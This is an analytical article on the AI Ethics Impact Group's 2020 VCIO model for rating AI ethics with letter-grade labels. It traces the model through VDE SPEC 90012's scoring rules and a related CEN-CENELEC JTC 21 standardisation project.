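# The VCIO model of the AI Ethics Impact Group and its influence on European AI standards

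## 2020: a report proposes a way to measure AI ethics

The VCIO model is a scheme for checking how far an artificial intelligence (AI) system fulfils ethical values such as transparency or privacy. The letters stand for values, criteria, indicators and observables, four levels that lead from an abstract value down to something people can see or measure. Seventeen authors from German universities, research institutes and associations presented the model in April 2020, along with a label that would show the result as letter grades, like the energy label on a refrigerator. VDE, the engineering association that led the work, turned the model into a full specification in 2022. The European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act then took up a project with a similar structure.

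### The authors and their problem

VDE was founded in 1893 and had 36,000 members in 2020. It works on research, product testing and standardisation, and represents Germany in several European and international standards bodies. Its partner, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, is a foundation and think tank that was studying how automated decisions affect society. Sebastian Hallensleben, who ran VDE's AI portfolio, led the project, and Carla Hustedt headed the foundation's work on the ethics of algorithms. Their co-authors were mostly philosophers, computer scientists and specialists in technology assessment. The whole team called itself the AI Ethics Impact Group. According to the University of Tübingen's *From principles to practice* (2020), work began in October 2019, so the report took about half a year.

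The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* responded to a surplus of guidelines. Governments, companies and researchers had published well over a hundred, and nearly all named the same handful of values, but it remained unclear how companies should apply them. Oversight bodies had no standard to measure against, and developers worried about new red tape. The Bertelsmann Stiftung had run into the same problem with its own Algo.Rules, nine principles for designing algorithmic systems that it published in April 2019. In its summary of the 2020 report, also titled *From principles to practice*, the foundation conceded that putting the rules into practice was still a challenge.

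A table in Hallensleben's lecture slides, *Operationalising Trust* (2023), compares 21 AI ethics guidelines, including the OECD's recommendation and Google's principles. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appear in 17 of them, but 19 contain no notes on technical implementation.

The group rejected two other ways of closing this gap. Andreas Kaminski, a co-author and philosopher at Stuttgart's supercomputing centre, explained why in HLRS's *Putting Ethics into Practice in Artificial Intelligence*. Developers could build ethical rules into the algorithm, but no set of rules would find international agreement across all uses. Companies could set up internal advisory boards, but these might soon become a formality. A standardised description of the system avoids both problems because it requires agreement only on what to measure and how to report it.

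Standards bodies write such descriptions. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering, write European standards through committees of experts, who join through their national standards bodies. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022), one European standard can replace 34 conflicting national ones. The European Commission can also request a harmonised standard, which translates the requirements of an EU law into technical specifications. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, once the EU's Official Journal cites that standard, a product that complies with it has a presumption of conformity, so authorities must prove that the product breaks the law. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint technical committee for AI standards, in 2021. In April 2020, neither JTC 21 nor a draft of the AI Act existed. The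 Commission had published a white paper on AI that February, and the group timed its report to the consultation on it.

### From a value down to an observable

The University of Stuttgart credits the idea behind the model to the philosopher Christoph Hubig, a co-author of the report, who had already published a paper on the politics of indicators in 2016. The top level of the model is a value, a general concern that should guide action. A criterion defines what counts as fulfilling or violating the value. Assessors usually can't observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, so they use indicators, which the group phrased as questions about the system or the organisation around it. An observable is one of the graded answers to such a question. Here is one strand of the group's example for transparency.

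| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Transparency |
| Criterion | Disclosure of the origin of data sets |
| Indicator | Is the origin of the data documented? |
| Best observable | Yes: full logging of training and operating data, with version control |
| Middle observable | Yes, but an intermediary such as the data supplier does the logging |
| Worst observable | No logging or control of the data |

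Other indicators have more grades. For the question of who can get information about the data and the model, the answers range from everyone, to all people directly affected, to trusted intermediaries such as regulators and courts, to nobody. The transparency example has three criteria and twelve indicators. The group also developed eighteen indicators for justice and fourteen for accountability, but none for the other three values on its label. It called the examples work in progress, too incomplete for direct use.

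Some of these questions concern the technology and others the organisation that builds or runs it. For example, an assessor asks whether anyone can inspect the model for weaknesses and whether the operator has an ombudsperson. The group deliberately included both kinds because properties of a system are easier to verify and compare, but much of the harm or benefit depends on how an organisation uses the system. It thought that relying on process alone would invite "fig leaf behaviour" from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments.

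Rafaela Hillerbrand, another co-author of the 2020 report, returned to the model in *Implementing AI ethics* (2025), written with Martin and Schmidt. They call the model a practicable way to compare and measure ethical aspects of AI systems, but observe that it contains no principles, despite the report's title. They use "value" for a description of a good state of affairs and "principle" for a rule about how to act. They therefore add principles as a fifth level between values and criteria, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

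### Why the lower levels need decisions of their own

The group denied that a committee could agree on the values and then let engineers derive the model's lower levels from them. It illustrated this with Hubig's example of a lake. People agree that the lake should have good water, but those who drink from it mean drinking water quality, and those who fish in it mean water that sustains the food chain of the fish. Both criteria are reasonable readings of the same value, and both use the phosphate level as an indicator, but a low level suits the drinkers and harms the fish population. The notion of water quality doesn't determine which criterion should take priority.

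The same holds at the lower levels. Someone who has chosen resource depletion as a criterion of sustainability must still decide which resources to count, and that choice depends partly on what data exist. Each level therefore requires a new normative decision, which the group wanted people to make through deliberation, with scientific and technical advice. This means that people can agree on values fairly easily, but have harder disagreements about the indicators and grades.

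In the VCIO model, one indicator under justice concerns bias in the training data. Its highest-graded observable requires the system to ensure demographic parity together with equality of odds and opportunity. Demographic parity means that each group of people receives favourable decisions at the same rate. Equality of odds means that the system approves qualified people at the same rate *t* in every group, and unqualified people at the same rate *f*. If a share *p* of a group is qualified, the group's overall approval rate is *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*. Where *p* differs between two groups, their overall rates can match only if *t* equals *f*, meaning that the system approves qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. In such cases a useful system cannot earn the top grade, and somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

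Values can also conflict, as when a more transparent system protects privacy less. The group admitted that measurement does not help here and that somebody has to rank the values. Regulators can do this for a field of application, in negotiation with those affected, and users can do it according to their own preferences, for instance by demanding more than the legal minimum.

The group offered two strategies for the ranking, drawn from what it called the tradition of wisdom ethics. The first is to start with the most urgent problem, meaning the one that would make further action difficult if left unsolved. The second is to give precedence to values that reach beyond the situation at hand. These include option values, which concern how many courses of action remain open later, and legacy values, which concern people's ability to judge their own decisions. If reliability conflicts with privacy,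 for example, one would ask whether giving up some privacy narrows people's future choices or leaves them unable to view the consequences critically. These are sensible questions for a debate, but this is the least developed part of the model because the group gave no procedure for applying them and worked through no AI case.

### The label and its grades

Few buyers would read 44 indicators, so the group proposed a label that consumers could understand at a glance. It rates six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. Each value gets a letter grade, with A meaning complete or nearly complete fulfilment. The group suggested five to seven grades, enough to tell systems apart without cluttering the label. The label has no overall grade, so a weak result on transparency stays visible even when the result on privacy is strong.

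The choice of values followed existing guidelines. The Bertelsmann Stiftung says it drew on more than 100, though the table on Hallensleben's slides covers only 21. The six values match the six most frequent themes in that table, which have 15 to 17 mentions each. The last of these themes combines the common good, sustainability and well-being, but the label covers only environmental sustainability. Human oversight came next with 12 mentions and has no letter of its own on the label. It later became one of the ten areas in which the Commission requested harmonised standards.

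The group defined some of the values more broadly than their names suggest. Justice includes the working conditions of the people who label training data, often for low pay, and reliability includes resistance to cyberattacks. Environmental sustainability covers the electricity that models use and the disposal of old hardware.

The group considered two methods for combining many observables into one letter grade. The first is averaging, as in school, where a D on one mathematics test and a B on another make a C. The second is to set minimum requirements, as in water quality ratings, where a bad phosphate level lowers the result regardless of the salt level. Under this method, whoever writes the standard sets the lowest acceptable answer to every indicator for each grade. The value being rated then receives the best grade for which the system meets all the minimum requirements.

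Averaging the indicator grades can give a very different result from requiring every indicator to reach at least the grade on the label. Suppose a system earns an A on three of a value's indicators and a D on the fourth. With A counted as 1 and D as 4, the average is 1.75, which rounds to a B. If every indicator must reach the label's grade, the value gets a D.

The group recommended minimum requirements because it considered the indicators necessary conditions, all equally important, so a good answer to one could not make up for a bad answer to another. It gave the persuasive example of a company that checks its system for bias but does nothing about what it finds, and so achieves no more than a company that never checked. It is less clear that the argument applies to all 44 indicators. Public access to a model's hyperparameters (the settings that govern how it learns) hardly seems necessary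 for transparency in the way that acting on a bias check is for fairness. The group allowed that some observables might compensate for others, and noted that a model already in wide use and well tested might need less additional testing. VDE's 2022 specification brought averaging back for some indicators.

The group also acknowledged that a provider whose system has a B for some value gains nothing by improving a single indicator, because the grade stays the same until the weakest indicators improve too. To address this, it suggested adding a plus sign for systems with a certain number of higher-rated indicators. It did not set the thresholds, because it thought this would take long negotiations with everyone concerned. It also left open who should award the grades. Its first idea was that manufacturers could declare grades E to G themselves, while A to D would require an independent assessment.

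### A separate measure for the context

The grade a system needs depends on how it is used. The group therefore kept the label, which describes the system and stays the same in every use, separate from a second tool, the risk matrix, which determines how demanding the requirements should be. For example, software that estimates whether a convicted offender will reoffend carries the same label whether a court consults it in a parole hearing or a social service uses it to plan support after release, but a regulator may well ask for higher grades in the first case.

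The matrix comes from earlier work by the computer scientists Tobias Krafft, one of the authors, and Katharina Zweig. Its horizontal axis shows the intensity of potential harm, which covers effects on fundamental rights, the number of people affected, and effects on society as a whole. The group warned against simply multiplying damage by probability, since this could rate leaving home without an umbrella before a storm as equal to a nuclear accident. The vertical axis shows how far people depend on the decision. They depend on it less if a human reviews the output, if they can avoid the system or switch to another, and if they can challenge a decision and have it corrected.

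A single recommendation algorithm can land almost anywhere on this grid. Choosing clothing advertisements puts it near the bottom left, selecting job advertisements somewhere in the middle, and controlling access to medicines or therapies at the top right. Krafft and Zweig divided the grid into five classes:

- Class 0 needs no rating. The group expected most AI systems to fall here.
- Class 1 brings first transparency duties, including an interface through which outsiders can test the system as a black box.
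- Class 2 adds full disclosure of the input data to an audience that the regulator chooses, and claims about quality that others can verify.
- Class 3 permits only decisions that humans can understand, which rules out many machine learning methods.
- Class 4 permits no AI system at all. The example is autonomous weapons.

A regulator could then require, for example, at least a B for every value in class 2. The group left it to regulators to draw the lines between the classes and set the grades each class requires. Hallensleben later said that the acceptable level is a political decision that every jurisdiction makes differently. This division of labour suits a standards body well, because engineers from many countries can agree on a scale without agreeing on what to allow. The proposal was also a response to the Commission's white paper, which sorted AI applications only into high risk and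 everything else.

The label's independence from context is doubtful. The group wanted a rating to be available before anyone uses the system, but several of its accountability indicators concern the institution that operates it, such as whether the institution has assigned responsibilities and whether those responsible know their duties. A manufacturer cannot answer these questions for customers it does not yet have. Martin and colleagues, who tried their extended model on a robot for radiological emergencies and on a face-swapping program, think it unlikely that the same indicators would suit every system. Rating a system separately from its context works better for properties of the software than for the organisational half of the model.

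### What the group asked of the standards committees

The Bertelsmann Stiftung acknowledged that neither the label nor the matrix had been tested in practice, and half of the values still lacked indicators. The group proposed that European standards committees gather experts and stakeholders to refine and complete the VCIO descriptions of the values, and perhaps also change which values were included and what they were called. It asked the Commission to support the committees and meanwhile to prepare legislation that would give the scheme a status like that of the energy label. Hallensleben told HLRS that the group had already been talking to the Commission's key AI people for several months.

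The AI Ethics Impact Group named four bodies working on AI ethics standards: the CEN-CENELEC Focus Group on AI, a working group of the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the P7000 committees of the engineering association IEEE, and the IEC's SEG 10. SEG 10's task was to develop broadly applicable ethical guidelines for IEC committees, according to ANSI's *Ethics in Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2019). The group stated that some of these bodies had already discussed elements of the labelling and classification approach and received them "broadly favourably", but it did not specify which bodies or which elements. Hallensleben convened both the Focus Group and SEG 10, so the statement is better evidence that the proposal had reached the committees than that they had judged it independently. The Focus Group mattered most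 for what followed. Its roadmap was among the documents on which CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, and Hallensleben became the new committee's chair.

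## 2022: VDE turns the model into a specification with scoring rules

VDE completed the model itself without waiting for the European committees. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) lists 15 criteria and 53 indicators with their grades, and adds rules for converting the answers into letter scores. VDE published it on 25 April 2022 as VDE SPEC 90012.

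### A specification by a consortium

Christoph Peylo of the engineering company Bosch and Dirk Slama of the Digital Trust Forum initiated the project. Hallensleben led it, and his VDE colleagues Andreas Hauschke and Stefanie Hildebrandt wrote the specification. The project group included another 17 experts, ten of them from companies: four from the chemical producer BASF, three from Siemens, two from SAP and one from the testing company TÜV Süd. The others worked at universities in Karlsruhe, Tübingen and Darmstadt, at a Steinbeis institute and at iRights.Lab, which had developed the Algo.Rules with the Bertelsmann Stiftung. Seven project members had also written the 2020 report. None of the listed members represented the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a consumer organisation, a trade union or a public authority.

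VDE's rules allow a consortium to develop a VDE SPEC without involving all potential stakeholders. VDE published no draft of this one, so outsiders had no text to comment on beforehand. In his 2023 slides, Hallensleben defined standardisation as building consensus among all relevant stakeholders and then putting that consensus into concrete terms. By that definition, the consortium did only the second part. It fixed the grades without the long negotiations that the 2020 group had expected. Following a VDE SPEC does not give a company any presumption of conformity with EU law.

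The consortium had the coming AI Act in mind and took its definition of an AI system from the Commission's 2021 proposal. It hoped that a single description could both demonstrate a product's compliance with the Act and set the product apart from its competitors. The specification is meant for products that need particularly high trust. It contains no risk matrix or minimum grades, which companies, users and governments can set for themselves.

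### From six values to five

VDE SPEC 90012 covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Privacy and reliability now have indicators, which they lacked in 2020. Environmental sustainability no longer has a letter of its own. It became one of three criteria under fairness, the new name for justice:

- Fairness during development has seven indicators, for example on bias in the data and on marginalised groups.
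- Working and supply chain conditions have two, one on the people who label data and one on human rights and child labour among suppliers.
- Ecology has three, on the electricity used in development, the energy consumed in training and the disposal of electronic waste.

The new name, "fairness", fits this list poorly. The AI Ethics Impact Group had preferred "justice" in 2020 because "fairness" mostly refers to the outcomes of algorithms. The consortium chose the narrower word even though it widened the value to include solar power and scrap hardware. Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand went back to "justice" in their extended model, arguing that it also covers human rights and equity.

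The consortium also dropped the demand that a system satisfy both demographic parity and equality of odds. It instead assesses whether the developer has committed to a definition of fairness and has metrics that match it, so developers no longer have to satisfy definitions that conflict mathematically. An A requires the target group and marginalised groups to help write the definition and develop the metrics. But none of the seven indicators limits how far error rates may differ between groups. A developer can score well by defining, measuring and documenting fairness carefully, even if the measurements show that the system is unfair.

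The consortium dropped the accountability questions about whether the operating institution has assigned responsibilities, has insurance and deals openly with mistakes. Most of the new questions concern logging, feedback channels and human oversight, such as whether a person can take over from the system quickly. A manufacturer can answer most of these before it has any customers, which solves part of the problem with a label that is supposed to be independent of context.

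The question about the origin of data, which appeared in the 2020 example, is now indicator T1.1. Its grades are as follows.

| Grade | Is the data's origin documented? |
|---|---|
| A | Yes, in structured datasheets with detailed information on how the data were handled, who collected them and by what method |
| B | Yes, in structured datasheets, but some of this information is missing |
| C | Yes, there is some information on these points, but no structured datasheet |
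| D | Only general information on the origin |
| E | (blank) |
| F | (blank) |
| G | No |

Many other indicators also have blanks. The question whether the organisation complies with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has only an A for yes and a G for no. These blanks affect the result once the letters are converted to numbers.

### How the grades are calculated

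Each letter stands for a number of penalty points, rising by one per letter from 0 for A to 6 for G. Hauschke and Hildebrandt distinguish ordinary "score indicators" from anchor indicators, which can decide a whole criterion. A negative anchor is a necessary condition for the criterion, and a positive anchor is a sufficient one.

1. The assessor chooses an observable for every indicator. Some indicators are skippable, meaning that the assessor leaves them out if they do not apply. If a system has several parts, such as several data sets, the part with the lowest grade determines the grade of the indicator.
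2. If a negative anchor has a G, the whole criterion gets a G and the calculation for that criterion ends. With an F or better, the anchor counts as an ordinary indicator.
3. If a positive anchor has an A, the whole criterion gets an A. With any lower grade, it too counts as an ordinary indicator.
4. If no anchor has decided the matter, the assessor adds up the points, divides by the number of indicators that apply, rounds the result and converts it back to a letter.
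5. The assessor averages the criteria in the same way to get the grade of the value. There are no anchors at this level.

The rounding rule is ambiguous. Assessors should round the average "to the next integer", which could mean the nearest integer or the next one up. The only example in the text, an A and a B that average 0.5 and round to 1, fits both readings. An average of 1.25 would give a B on the first reading and a C on the second. The phrase "rounded average", which also appears in the rules, suggests the nearest integer, but assessors could reasonably disagree.

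Suppose a criterion has four indicators, graded A, A, A and G. The result depends on which indicators are anchors, and the rounding problem does not arise.

| Anchors | Calculation | Grade of the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The G belongs to a negative anchor | Ends at step 2 | G |
| There are no anchors | (0 + 0 + 0 + 6) / 4 = 1.5, which rounds to 2 | C |
| One A belongs to a positive anchor, and the G to an ordinary indicator | Ends at step 3 | A |

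The same four answers can therefore get the best grade, the worst grade or one in between. If the criterion gets a G and the value has one other criterion with an A, the value scores (6 + 0) / 2 = 3, which is a D. With three other criteria at A, the value scores 6 / 4 = 1.5, which is a C. The more criteria a value has, the less a failed negative anchor affects its grade.

Whoever designates the anchors thus has a great deal of influence, but the consortium hardly used it. The tables mark only one anchor among the 53 indicators, a positive one about how anonymous the data are. If the developer can justify that a data set contains no personal data, the criterion on protecting personal data gets an A regardless of the other answers, which is sensible because there is little left to protect. In his slides, Hallensleben used the question about the origin of data as an example of a negative anchor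 and called it a prerequisite for the other questions about the data set, but the published specification does not mark this question (T1.1) or any other as a negative anchor. The second row of the example is therefore the normal case.

### What averaging gives up

Under the minimum requirements that the 2020 group recommended, ratings of A, A, A and G give a G for both the criterion and the value. VDE SPEC 90012 keeps this rule only for the parts of a system, where the rating of the worst data set counts.

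Averaging rewards partial improvements. If a provider has the grades D, D, D and G, the average is 3.75 and the criterion gets an E. If the provider raises one D to an A, the average falls to 3 and the criterion gets a D. Under minimum requirements, the criterion would stay at G.

Because scores are averaged, a good letter no longer guarantees anything about the individual answers beneath it. Privacy has three criteria, and the first consists only of the question about GDPR compliance. An organisation that answers no gets a G on that criterion, but if it earns an A on the other two, the average is 2 and the label shows a C for privacy. A buyer would hardly expect a C to be compatible with a breach of privacy law. A single negative anchor would not prevent this, because anchors have no effect at the level of the value.

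Fairness has a similar problem. A system with a G for fairness in development and an A for both working conditions and ecology gets a C. So does a system with a G for ecology and an A for the other two. The first may discriminate against people, while the second uses dirty electricity. A separate letter for environmental sustainability, as in 2020, would show the difference.

The averages also give some indicators more weight than others, which nobody appears to have justified. Hauschke and Hildebrandt state only that all criteria have the same significance. Under reliability, the criterion for the system's design has eight indicators and the one for its operation has two. Because the two criteria count equally, each indicator for operation has four times the weight of each indicator for design. This difference results from how the authors grouped the indicators, although a plan for what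 happens when a sensor fails may well deserve more weight than a list of technical documents.

### Whether a failure should carry upward

Martin and colleagues examined this weakness using the example of an AI-assisted robot that searches for radiological hazards. They treated the indicator on security against attacks as a negative anchor. In VDE SPEC 90012 only a G counts as failure, but they argued that a D, which means the provider has defined its security measures only in part, could already be unacceptable when lives depend on the robot.

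In their fictional calculation, the D makes the whole criterion a D. If the failure stops there, the averages at the higher levels improve to a C and then to a B, which is the robot's grade for well-being, the value at the top. If the failure carries upward, every level gets a D. The first result seems hard to defend for a system that has failed a test its assessors considered indispensable.

In another thought experiment by Martin and colleagues, the robot detects 95% of people in general but only 50% of people of colour. They would let this failure carry up to the value of justice, since someone the robot overlooks could die. Their comparison is a program that swaps faces in private photographs and works less well when the two people have different skin colours. Here they saw a case for counting the weakness as only one low grade among others, as long as users can see it. They concluded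 that assessors should decide for each use which indicators are anchors, which grade counts as failure and how far up a failure extends.

This would make assessments suit each use better, but it would undo much of the purpose of the label. A B for one product might follow from different rules than a B for another, and nobody could calculate either grade without knowing the product's use. A standard could instead designate a few negative anchors for all systems and let a failure on one limit the grade for the whole value. Labels would remain comparable, but the committee would have to agree on which requirements are indispensable for every system.

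Despite these objections, Martin and colleagues reused most of the specification. They kept its criteria for accountability and privacy, most of those for transparency and fairness, and, with small changes, those for reliability. But they rebuilt the top of the model around three values, well-being, justice and understanding, and reclassified transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability as principles. They also added criteria such as informed consent and the avoidance of misuse.

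### How the values were chosen and defined

In *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving*, Corrêa, Santos and colleagues (2024) called the VCIO approach a valid contribution but objected that the source of its values was unclear. The 2020 report mentions a meta-analysis of relevant publications, but Corrêa and colleagues could not find out how it was conducted.

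The 2020 report refers readers to a review by Thilo Hagendorff, one of the report's co-authors, for a detailed analysis of the principles under discussion. The table of 21 guidelines in Hallensleben's slides names each document and marks the themes it mentions, so anyone can check the counts. The table shows where the 2020 headings came from, but not why the authors picked these documents.

The criteria under the headings also have little basis in the counts. Only one of the 21 documents in the table mentions "hidden costs", which include data labelling, energy and resources, yet two of the three fairness criteria in VDE SPEC 90012 deal largely with these issues. There are good reasons to include them, but the choice was a judgement and did not reflect a consensus among guidelines. Corrêa and colleagues are right that it needed an explanation.

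In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared how seven documents treat transparency, including the AI Act, the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems and VDE SPEC 90012. At least two researchers checked each document against a list of criteria, and a larger group settled disagreements. The researchers found that no two documents had fully compatible conceptions of transparency. Three of the documents, including the VDE specification, had an unclear definition of it or none. The specification was also the only one that did not treat a system's intended purpose as something transparency should reveal. But only the specification and the AI Act clearly addressed regulators and public authorities as an audience for transparency.

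The glossary in VDE SPEC 90012 defines explainability and two kinds of interpretability, but not transparency. This is partly deliberate, since the criteria in the VCIO model are supposed to define the value. The system's purpose is missing from the transparency section mostly because it appears under reliability, where an indicator covers whether the provider has described the intended uses and published them for users, auditors and regulators. A buyer who looks only at the transparency rating would still miss this information, and a committee that wanted to combine the specification with other documents would have to decide which information belongs under which heading.

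Corrêa and colleagues also objected that the model sets no prerequisites for a label. Companies, users or governments choose the minimum level themselves, which could undermine the approach if nobody measures the risks objectively. A company cannot decide for itself what an A means, so the objection is only partly right about the grades. But a product could carry the label with a G for every value, and the specification would not rule out its use in a hospital. In 2020 the risk matrix was meant to help regulators set such limits. Corrêa and colleagues proposed something closer to that matrix, with surveys that estimate an application's impact and recommendations based on the results.

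## 2022 to early 2024: a similar structure reaches the European committee

By the summer of 2023, JTC 21 had a project called "Artificial Intelligence trustworthiness characterisation". The name nearly repeats the end of VDE SPEC 90012's title, and the planned standard would also break trustworthiness down into criteria and observables. BSI's *NWIP trustworthiness characterisation*, the British standards body's invitation to comment on the new work item proposal, sets out the project's scope and purpose.

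### What the committee proposed

The standard was meant for providers who develop AI systems or build them into other products. It would define a small number of trustworthiness characteristics, in line with international standards, and list criteria for each. Providers would select the criteria relevant to their product and assess each one using a list of observables, which would refer to existing standards where possible.

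The selection would depend on the people concerned, the stage of the system's life cycle and its operational design domain, meaning the environments and situations in which the system is supposed to work. A provider of software that inspects machine parts could presumably leave out a criterion on the consent of those affected, while a provider of recruitment software could not. The standard would set out how to select criteria, and providers would have to justify their selection based on the context.

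Only the list of characteristics and the duty to select criteria would be binding. For the assessment, providers could choose among the observables or rely on another standard from their field. JTC 21 wanted a single scheme for every sector, which committees for particular industries could adopt, adapt or extend. It planned to test the scheme on examples from an ISO/IEC collection of AI use cases and to keep it manageable for small companies.

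Unlike VDE's consortium, the committee was aiming for a harmonised standard. It intended to align the text with Articles 9 to 15 of the draft AI Act, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems. An Annex Z, where such mappings usually appear, would explain how the text related to those articles. The proposal also came with a short overview of consumers' concerns, whereas VDE's consortium had included no consumer organisation.

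### When it began and who was responsible

BSI's notice is undated, but it refers to the 15 July 2022 text of Article 40 of the draft Act as the "latest version". The proposal therefore came at least eleven weeks after VDE SPEC 90012. The EU's member states agreed on a newer text of the Act that December, so JTC 21's experts probably wrote the proposal in the second half of 2022.

The characterisation project was formally under way by 12 July 2023 at the latest, when Luxembourg's data sheet on AI standards, Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), listed it as a prEN and one of six ongoing JTC 21 projects on trustworthy AI.

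The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), from CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's Task Group Inclusiveness, lists the work under Working Group 4, which deals with foundational and societal aspects. The group was also working on sustainable AI, AI that nudges people, and the competences of AI ethicists. Neither the newsletter nor BSI's notice names a project leader. Hallensleben chaired the whole committee, but that does not mean that he led this project or wrote the proposal. The January 2024 newsletter also reported a ballot on a new "Trustworthiness framework", which JTC 21 went on to develop as a standard.

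### The two schemes level by level

| | VDE SPEC 90012 | JTC 21 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | Five named values | A limited number of characteristics, not named in the scope |
| Criteria | 15, the same for every product | A list for each characteristic, from which the provider selects |
| Indicators | 53 questions | No separate level |
| Observables | Answers graded from A to G | A list for each criterion, with no mention of grades |
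| Organisation and processes | Included | Excluded unless relevant to measuring trustworthiness |
| Relation to risk | Independent of a product's risk | Designed around the Act's high-risk requirements |

Without the indicator level, an observable means something different in the JTC 21 proposal. In VDE SPEC 90012, observables are ranked answers to an indicator's question. When the question is whether anyone can extract personal data from the AI system, the best answer is a justified assurance that nobody can, and the worst is that the provider has taken no measures. In the JTC 21 proposal, observables come directly under the criterion, and providers can choose their assessment methods from them. An observable there is more like a test, such as trying to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Hauschke and Hildebrandt's glossary defines an observable as an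 observable or measurable quantity, which fits the JTC 21 proposal better than it fits the answers in their own tables.

Answers can be converted into a letter only if they are graded. The drafters may have had a scale in mind, since BSI published only a scope and a statement of purpose. But the stated purpose is compliance, and a provider needs to know which result is good enough to comply. BSI's notice mentions no such threshold, and VDE SPEC 90012 sets none.

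VDE SPEC 90012 leaves some room for context too. It states when an assessor may skip its five indicators on human oversight, depending on whether a person makes the final decision, can intervene in each decision or only monitors the system. Under the JTC 21 proposal, providers would make the choice, and they would select whole criteria. This answers the objection by Martin and colleagues that the same indicators are unlikely to suit every system, but it also lets providers drop criteria on which their product would do badly. Providers would have to justify their selection, but how well this prevents such omissions would depend on who checks the justification. Buyers also could not easily compare two products assessed on different criteria, and such comparison was the main purpose of the label.

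The largest difference in substance concerns organisations. Two of the three accountability criteria in VDE SPEC 90012 are "Processes in life cycle to ensure accountability" and "Corporate/institutional liability". The second covers feedback channels, including whether they are open to everyone with a justified interest or only to paying customers. The specification also covers suppliers and the people who label data. Most of this would fall outside the JTC 21 proposal, since a complaints office or a fair wage does not directly affect how the product behaves. The proposal would still cover questions about the system itself, such as whether a person can follow its entire reasoning or only the reasons for a single decision.

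The exception can be read broadly, however. Keeping a log of how a model was trained is a process, but without the log it may be impossible to verify much about the product. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the plan to align the standard with Articles 9 to 15, because Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management system, which is a process. Still, JTC 21 proposed to standardise mainly the system, whereas the AI Ethics Impact Group had wanted to rate the organisation too.

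### The evidence for a connection

Hallensleben is the most obvious link. In March 2022, VDE introduced him in its magazine as the head of the SPEC project and described the VCIO model as the project's scientific basis (VDE, 2022). His slide deck from later that year, *How standardisation brings AI trustworthiness into practice*, lists the 2020 report, the "AI Trust Standard & Label" and the chairmanship of JTC 21 on one slide about VDE's work. He also co-chaired an OECD working group on AI risk and belonged to a UNESCO expert group on AI ethics. VDE advised three departments of the European Commission and helped steer Germany's roadmap for AI standards.

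These roles gave Hallensleben ample opportunity to tell the committee about the model, but not the power to impose it. Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts about how the committee works for *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*. The committee decides by consensus, and one expert recalled presenting a proposal to which seven people objected within ten seconds. All seven came from different countries but worked for the same company. A chair who wanted a project on characterisation would still have needed national delegations and companies to accept it.

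A statement from Austria is more specific. A slide in *Internationale AI Standardisierung* (Paul and Wazir, 2022), shown on 18 October 2022, lists three European and national initiatives that "flow into" JTC 21: VDE SPEC 90012, the French research programme Confiance.ai, and a project on measurement for medical AI at PTB, Germany's national metrology institute. Martina Paul chaired the Austrian committee that follows JTC 21's work, and Rania Wazir was a member. Neither had worked on the specification, so they had less reason than VDE to exaggerate its importance. They spoke at about the time the proposal was taking shape, but did not connect the specification with a particular project or explain what the committee had taken from it.

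Hallensleben ended his July 2023 lecture with a diagram headed "Towards a European+ approach". It shows JTC 21 together with the planned AI Trust Alliance, which was to manage the label, and includes the words "Input" and "Interoperability". The diagram is good evidence that he saw the two efforts as connected, but its wording alone does not show whether the label work supplied ideas to the committee, received them, or both.

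The committee was open to outside material. In its 2022 business plan for JTC 21, CEN-CENELEC described a future framework that would combine national efforts with existing European frameworks and roadmaps. In slides from 2024, JTC 21 included the aim of building on "open consortial specifications (where available)". VDE SPEC 90012 is a consortium specification, but the slides do not name it.

The wording of the proposal may be the best evidence. "Trustworthiness characterisation" is an unusual phrase, and it appeared in the title of VDE's specification before JTC 21 used it. "Observables" is also an unusual name for the lowest level of a standard. Either could be a coincidence, but the committee's chair had just led the specification. Together, these facts make it likely that the drafters knew the VCIO model and borrowed some of its vocabulary.

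The model could also have reached the committee through two earlier reports, the CEN-CENELEC Focus Group's roadmap of October 2020 and the final report of the IEC's SEG 10, published in July 2021. VDE held the convenorship of SEG 10. Hallensleben listed both reports on a slide about the AI Ethics Impact Group in his 2023 lecture, which suggests that the 2020 proposal contributed to both. The slide does not show that either report adopted the four levels. Evidence that the roadmap did so would be important, because the roadmap helped to found JTC 21.

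### Other possible origins

BSI's notice does not mention the VCIO model, VDE or the label. Its drafters wrote that they "acknowledge" other initiatives on the same topics and had a strategy for aligning with them, and they used an annex to explain the project's position among other standards. They named international standardisation as a model, and the top of their scheme resembles ISO's work more than VDE's.

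An ISO/IEC report from 2020 already used the term "characteristics" of trustworthiness and gave twelve examples, which include all of VDE's five values except fairness. ISO's quality models for software also have a similar hierarchy, in which characteristics are divided into subcharacteristics that are assessed with measures. The Austrian slides from October 2022 listed the version for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, as an advanced draft, and it had been published by July 2023. Anyone who had worked with these models could have arrived at characteristics, criteria and something measurable without knowing the VCIO model.

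Confiance.ai was working with VDE by then, which complicates matters further. The programme had thirteen founding partners, including Airbus, Renault and Thales. On 10 October 2022 it announced a cooperation with a German consortium led by VDE, according to Euro Security's *Confiance.ai and VDE join forces to create the future franco-german label* (2022). The ten German partners, among them Bosch, Siemens, SAP and BASF, had all taken part in VDE SPEC 90012. The two sides planned a label for 2023, "closely connected to future harmonized standards", and a common frame of reference combining their previous work. A French government official said that the two sides had been working together for many months.

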